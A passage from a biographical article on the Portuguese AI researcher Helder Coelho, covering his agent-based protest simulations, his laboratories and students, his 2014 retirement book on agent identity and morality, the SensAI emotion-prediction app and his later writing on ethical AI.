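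Lemos's thesis compared the simulations with records of protests in African countries during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in December 2010. Across eight countries, the share of time with demonstrations under way rose from 16% to 57% after the uprisings began. Protests involving a tenth of the population or more were very unlikely, so a revolt by 44% seems implausible. An index of state legitimacy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.4 in every country except Mali, whereas Epstein had used values of 0.8 to 0.9. The two scales may not match, but the gap is a good reason to study the model at low legitimacy, as Lemos did. In some countries the index fell further after the protests began. Lemos took this as support for legitimacy feedback, though other causes could also have lowered the index.

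### Negotiation and electricity markets

Coelho's other long line of work on agents was more commercial. From 1999, he, Fernando Lopes and other colleagues designed agents that bargain by making offers and concessions. They published a formal model with an empirical evaluation in 2002, and later applied the approach to contracts between buyers and sellers of electricity. Separately, Trigo, Paulo Marques and Coelho built TEMMAS, a simulator of electricity markets, and presented it in 2009.

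### Laboratories and graduate programmes

At the Faculty of Sciences, Coelho co-founded the Center for Complexity Sciences. He coordinated LabMAC, a laboratory for computational models and architectures, from 1998, and LabMAg, which specialised in modelling agents, from 2004. In a chapter of the volume by Cortés and colleagues, Martins gives these dates, places LabMAC within the centre, and says that Coelho co-founded the Institute of Complexity Sciences within LabMAg. Coelho lists the centre, the institute and the pair of laboratories as three separate achievements and marks each one "in collaboration". He adds that the FCT, the national research funding agency, later recognised both laboratories.

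Coelho used complexity science to bring in people from outside computing. He and his colleagues started a series of workshops at Arrábida, south of Lisbon, with money from the Calouste Gulbenkian and Oriente foundations. He also supervised a social simulation of innovation in a technology park.

Martins credits Coelho with a central part in setting up two graduate programmes in 2007, both offering master's degrees and doctorates. One was in cognitive science, which combines fields such as psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and AI. Its students worked on topics including an empathetic artificial agent and how the brain understands sentences. The other, run jointly with ISCTE, applied complexity science to organisations. Lemos took his doctorate in complexity sciences, so the protest models came directly out of the work to set up these programmes.

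### Brazil and the Ibero-American community

After his doctorate, Coelho travelled to Brazil to arrange cooperation with universities and institutes in Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo and Bahia. He says these contacts later helped him support the creation of a Brazilian AI society, which he calls SBIA. SBIA is the abbreviation for the national AI symposium, so he may have meant the community around it.

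He also worked with the Spanish and Mexican AI associations to organise an Ibero-American community and its conference, IBERAMIA. He says it extended its activities to Argentina, Colombia and Chile while he was chair. His joint research with Brazil is better documented than his part in founding institutions there. The dblp bibliography lists papers he wrote with Rosa Vicari from 1988 to 2022, many on educational software, including AMPLIA, a learning environment for medical students. He also wrote with Jaime Sichman and others about coalitions of agents and about what a social simulation can prove.

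### Doctoral students

According to the cover of his 2014 book, Coelho supervised 23 doctoral students, five of them from Brazil, and 34 master's students. Martins names 28 doctoral students, with completion dates from 1986 to 2020. Four of them finished after the book appeared, which leaves 24, one more than Coelho counted. Martins's notes link five of those 24 to Brazil, matching Coelho's figure, so the extra name is probably a Portuguese student whom Coelho supervised jointly or left out by mistake.

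Several became professors. Vicari, who finished in 1990, holds a chair at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul. Marcelo Ladeira teaches at the University of Brasília, and Cecília Flores teaches at a federal university of health sciences in Porto Alegre. Daniele Sandler went into banking and advises the risk management board of Banco do Brasil. In Lisbon, Antunes joined the university's teaching staff and Jorge Louçã went to ISCTE. Louçã, who had worked with Coelho on maps of how people reason towards decisions, led a team that taught complexity science for a semester in Gujarat, India, in 2014. Two years later he chaired the jury for Lemos's doctorate, and Antunes and Coelho were also members.

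## Work and public views since retirement

### The last lesson

Coelho gave the fullest account of his views in *A Última Lição*, his retirement book of July 2014. He planned it as 45 minutes of teaching in three parts because he thought an audience could concentrate for twenty minutes at most. It is closer to a teacher's script than a memoir, and includes seven questions for the reader, homework and advice for doctoral students.

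The idea came from a doctoral student who told Coelho almost daily about the free online university courses he was following. Coelho found these conversations worked better than his ordinary classes. He hoped such courses would spare teachers from repeating lectures, though he admitted that studies of what students learned from the courses were discouraging.

His main claim is that a complex problem rarely fits inside one discipline. It usually lies on the border between two, and specialists from both have to talk and agree on what to do next. He calls a problem multidisciplinary if it needs several disciplines, and interdisciplinary if the researcher has to keep moving back and forth between them.

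Coelho illustrates this with an old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. An AI researcher describes each state of the puzzle by three values: the number of missionaries on the near bank, the number of cannibals there, and the side the boat is on. In the usual version, with three of each, the starting state is (3, 3, near). If two cannibals cross, the state becomes (3, 1, far). A program then searches for a series of permitted crossings that takes everyone to the far bank. A neuroscientist would ask which brain mechanisms a person uses to solve the puzzle, and a biologist might study how play affects the brains of rats or dogs.

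The example is weak support for his claim, because the search program solves the puzzle without using neuroscience or biology. His protest simulations support the claim better, because a programmer cannot represent a government's legitimacy until someone who studies politics has said what it consists of.

Coelho also recommends the four steps in the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945): understand the problem, sketch a plan, carry it out, then look back and improve it. He does not name Pólya here, but the title of the 1979 Prolog book he wrote with colleagues echoes Pólya's.

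### What agents lacked in 2014

By 2014, Coelho regarded the autonomy of artificial agents as an established fact, citing a NASA rover on Mars and the drones in Afghanistan. Neither is a strong example, because crews on the ground flew the drones and engineers on Earth planned much of the rover's work.

Coelho was less impressed by what agents did with their autonomy. In his view, they adapted poorly to their surroundings and lacked "qualities" in the novelist Robert Musil's sense, by which Coelho meant virtues that would make them behave well. They also had trouble in fields where people increasingly wanted someone to answer for a decision, such as social computing, the study of software through which people interact.

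His description of the battle scenes in *The Lord of the Rings* shows the first weakness, although he offers it as an example of progress. Each computer-generated warrior had a brain of up to 8,000 logical nodes and a list of 350 actions. Nobody could predict how a battle would turn out, so the film-makers ran several tests and cut the failures. A human and an orc stood shouting at each other without fighting, and some warriors walked off the field.

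The complaint about adaptation is now out of date. Agents built on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, can work through long programming jobs and change course when a step fails. It is much harder to tell whether any of them has something like a virtue, and better performance is not enough to show that one does.

Coelho drew on Damásio to argue for giving agents an identity, as he did to argue for giving them consciousness. Damásio divides the self into three layers. The last, the autobiographical self, carries a person's sense of the past and identity. Damásio also holds that consciousness arises when a self joins a mind. Coelho concluded that designers should work on agents' identities and that this work would lead on to consciousness. He wrote that an identity forms over time from what an agent does and the values it acquires. An agent with an identity could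 presumably recognise its past acts as its own and answer for them.

The step from identity to consciousness is the doubtful one. A company has an identity and bears legal responsibility, but nobody thinks it is conscious. A program could likewise keep a reliable record of its decisions and its reasons for them without any inner experience. Damásio's theory may explain how people come to have identities, but that does not mean a machine has to get one in the same way.

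### Morality without a theory

The lack of a convincing theory of morality is a more serious difficulty for designers, and Coelho raises it himself.

He reaches this point through a review by Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of AI, of Patricia Churchland's book *Braintrust*. According to Coelho, Boden concluded that people solve moral problems by looking for an action that satisfies as many constraints as possible, and sometimes by reasoning from analogy or learned associations, rather than by deduction. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend might pass an injured stranger on the way. If he deduces what to do from the rule "keep your promises", he will walk on. If he treats the promise as one constraint among several, he can weigh it against the injury and the chance that someone else will help, and will probably stop and telephone the friend.

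This idea is attractive to an AI researcher because programs that satisfy constraints are a standard tool. But somebody still has to choose the constraints and decide how much each one matters, which is most of the moral problem. Coelho recognises this gap. He writes that scientists know too little about how the brain works, and that imaging techniques have not resolved the matter. As an exercise, he asks the reader why people find some kinds of behaviour more rewarding than others.

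His use of philosophy is not always reliable. He says Boden doubted David Hume's belief that an obligation can follow from a fact. That reverses the usual reading of Hume, who complained that writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how.

Elsewhere in the book, Coelho leans towards Churchland's view that morality grows out of empathy and social bonds, rather than Marc Hauser's view that it is innate. He also cites the primatologist Frans de Waal's observations of apes helping and comforting one another. As Coelho summarises it, animals help an injured companion because they will need help themselves sooner or later. This might explain how morality began, but a designer would still have to decide what an agent should do when helping brings no return.

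Near the end he turns to artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. He attributes the growing interest in it to progress in neuroscience and cognitive science. He says the project had expanded well beyond logical reasoning to include judging social situations, perceiving what is morally at stake, revising mistaken beliefs and using emotion to guide decisions. He treats bringing machines closer to human nature as a path to better choices and does not discuss what might go wrong if this succeeds.

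Coelho lists Google's purchase of DeepMind among the acquisitions that reveal the large companies' long-term strategies, but he also lists a purchase of Yahoo by Microsoft that never happened. Another of his exercises concerns the dispute between the linguist Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, over how far language processing should rely on statistics. Coelho asks about the reasons for the dispute and does not take a side.

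### Portugal's trained researchers

In the last chapter, Coelho mostly attacks Portuguese policy during the years of austerity. He argues on economic grounds that the state pays to train researchers, fails to plan what to do with them, and loses them to countries that benefit without paying for the training. He calls the government of 2011 to 2014 tragic for the country.

He supports this with several figures, mostly from newspapers and published rankings:

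- Spending on research and development fell by about 10.7% between 2009 and 2012, and its share of national income slipped from 1.64% to a provisional 1.50%.
- State spending on education fell by about 22% over the same years, before adjusting for inflation.
- In a 2013 ranking of 148 countries, Portugal came 16th for the availability of scientists and engineers and 20th for the quality of its research institutions, but 111th for its capacity to retain talent.

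The ranking is his best evidence, because it separates training researchers from keeping them. But austerity was probably not the only cause. Coelho says in the preface that only about 3% of people with doctorates in Portugal worked in industry and services, compared with 70% in Europe, and that small and medium-sized firms made up about 99% of Portuguese industry. He gives no source for the comparison, but if it is roughly right, Portugal had too few jobs for researchers outside universities well before the cuts.

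He also accused the funding agency FCT of favouring health and freezing information technology. He pointed out that medical doctors held the posts of secretary of state for science, president of the FCT and president of the national science council. As a professor of informatics, he had a stake in the matter. He wanted universities to intervene more in national life and complained that governments never listened to them.

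### Fear of AI and a cooperative field

On 27 June 2016 Coelho gave a public talk on some of these themes at the Faculty of Sciences, shortly before the sixtieth anniversary of AI as a field. It was titled *Anda Tudo à Volta da Inteligência* ("Everything Revolves Around Intelligence"). In the summary on the University of Lisbon poster, he says that intelligence has entered public debate and still raises ethical questions about choice and decision. His example is Tesla's "driverless" cars, though at the time these still needed a driver's supervision. The usual question about such cars is what one should do when it cannot avoid a crash and must endanger either its passengers or pedestrians.

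Coelho acknowledges that AI frightens people, as drones do, and asks what to do about the weaknesses of science. He asks whether one might reply in the manner of Garcia de Orta, a sixteenth-century Portuguese physician in Goa who trusted his own observations of Indian plants and drugs over ancient authorities. Coelho probably meant that people should meet fear of AI with observation, but the summary ends with the question.

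The poster also says he backed a proposal in 2014 for a Mind-Brain College, which the university was still evaluating. By August 2017 he was listing the college as an affiliation, alongside the research institute BioISI, and IST Press calls him a member of the college. The college is an interdisciplinary unit that brings together several of the university's schools, according to Universidade de Lisboa's *Mind-Brain College* page. It runs joint doctoral programmes, and its *Who we are* page says these favour supervision shared between institutions. Coelho had recommended something very similar in his last lesson.

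His next general statement, the 34-page book chapter *Living with Digital Worlds* (Coelho, 2017), was more cheerful. He attributed AI's return to the news to large investments and to advances in machine learning, speech, robotics and agents. He argued that researchers could go on innovating by studying animal and human behaviour, and how brains store information, more closely. He also saw the rival schools of AI becoming more willing to combine their techniques and to recognise limitations and dangers, and he took this as a sign of a more democratic and mature field. As an example of the dangers, he cited Facebook's emotion study, in which researchers altered users' news feeds to test whether moods spread.

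His forecast has proved only partly correct. The large advances since then have come mainly from one family of techniques, neural networks trained on ever more data, and have drawn little on new findings about the brain.

### SensAI+Expanse

Coelho's most concrete work on emotion after he retired was SensAI, an Android app he developed with Nuno Henriques, who held a doctoral grant from the university, and the psychologist Leonel Garcia-Marques. The app sent data to Expanse, a set of programs on remote servers. The researchers used the two together to try to predict a person's emotional valence (whether they felt positive, neutral or negative) at a given time and place.

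Users reported their feelings by tapping one of three faces. The app recorded the time and location, and if someone tapped several times in quick succession, it kept only the last tap. It also estimated the mood of diary entries and Twitter posts from their wording. To save memory and power, it discarded movements under ten metres. Expanse later filled in the gaps where readings had not changed. It then built a separate prediction model for each person, dividing the map into squares one kilometre across.

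In *SensAI+Expanse Adaptation on Human Behaviour Towards Emotional Valence Prediction* (2019), Henriques, Coelho and Garcia-Marques compared four methods by their F1 scores. The F1 score combines how often a model is right when it predicts a feeling with how often it predicts that feeling when the user reported it. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Average F1 score | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from how often each feeling occurs | 0.600 | 46 seconds |
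| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 1 h 46 min |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 0.910 | 1 h 55 min |
| Neural network | 0.907 | 24 h 35 min |

They chose extreme gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It matched the neural network in a fraction of the time and let them see which facts influenced a prediction.

These scores may be unreliable. Henriques and colleagues first used another measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which the guessing method reached a median of nearly 0.8. A method that ignores the evidence should score about zero. They suspected a fault and switched to F1, which gave a more believable baseline. But changing the measure does not explain the impossible result, so an error in the data or the calculation may have remained.

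*SensAI+Expanse Emotional Valence Prediction Studies with Cognition and Memory Integration* (Henriques, Coelho and Garcia-Marques, 2020), the second paper, used the same participants to study age and gender. The team made the app public instead of recruiting participants, and 57 people in ten countries installed it. Eight did not give their age and gender, which left 18 women and 31 men. The prediction models covered only 31 of these 49 people, because the others' reports were too one-sided to learn from. Nearly two thirds of the 31 models scored above 0.9, and the worst scored 0.68. The day of the week was the strongest influence for 20 people, the hour for eight and the location for three. One typical participant was likely to feel positive on a Sunday morning regardless of location, but not on a Tuesday.

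Women aged 34 or over reported far more positive feelings than younger women or men of their own age. The p-value for the comparison with older men was about 10 to the power of minus 67, so small that the test must have counted individual reports and not people. Only nine women were in the older group, so one or two cheerful users who reported often could have produced much of the difference. The finding that the models worked equally well for both sexes and all ages also rests on just 31 people. Henriques and colleagues acknowledged other limits, including that they knew nothing about the users' health.

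The app was also far from the agents Coelho had imagined in 2014. SensAI's "empathy" score was a progress bar that rose when the user reported feelings and fell as time passed. It may have encouraged people to keep reporting, but it required no identity or consciousness.

### From moral agents to responsible developers

Coelho kept writing about morality after his last lesson, usually with co-authors. The dblp bibliography lists two such papers in 2019. He wrote one with Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa on how societies of agents could regulate their exchanges morally, and the other with Beatriz Assunção Ribeiro and two other colleagues on the law of driverless cars. In 2021 he, Rosa Vicari and two others published *A Proposal for Artificial Moral Pedagogical Agents*, a six-page paper that drew on his interest in moral agents and his long collaboration with Vicari on teaching software.

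He returned to the subject as sole author in *On Developing Ethical AI*, a ten-page paper for the Portuguese AI conference in 2022. Coelho writes that AI and related technologies can do people deliberate harm through drones, robots, apps, platforms and fake news on social networks, and that no regulations protect them. He adds that people often cannot understand these systems' decisions or get a simple explanation of them. He concludes that developers need responsible ways to build intelligent systems and agents without high risks or strange behaviour, and that offering benefits is not enough.

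In 2014 he had asked for agents that could take responsibility for who they were. Here he asks people to develop them responsibly, which is more practical because it doesn't require a theory of consciousness first. His examples, spreading fake news and sending drones to war, are also things people do. In the acknowledgements he thanks Ribeiro for years of discussion about driverless cars and their dangers, and gives the use of drones in the war in Ukraine as a recent case of technology without ethics.

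The claim that no regulations existed is overstated. The European Union's data protection law had restricted some fully automated decisions since 2018, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. The claim is fairer as a complaint about protection in practice, particularly against weapons. Coelho's references include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, two books on the danger of losing control of very capable AI, but citing them does not show that he shares this concern.

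As of January 2026, the dblp bibliography listed no work by Coelho after 2022, and no paper by him on large language models or the regulation that followed them.
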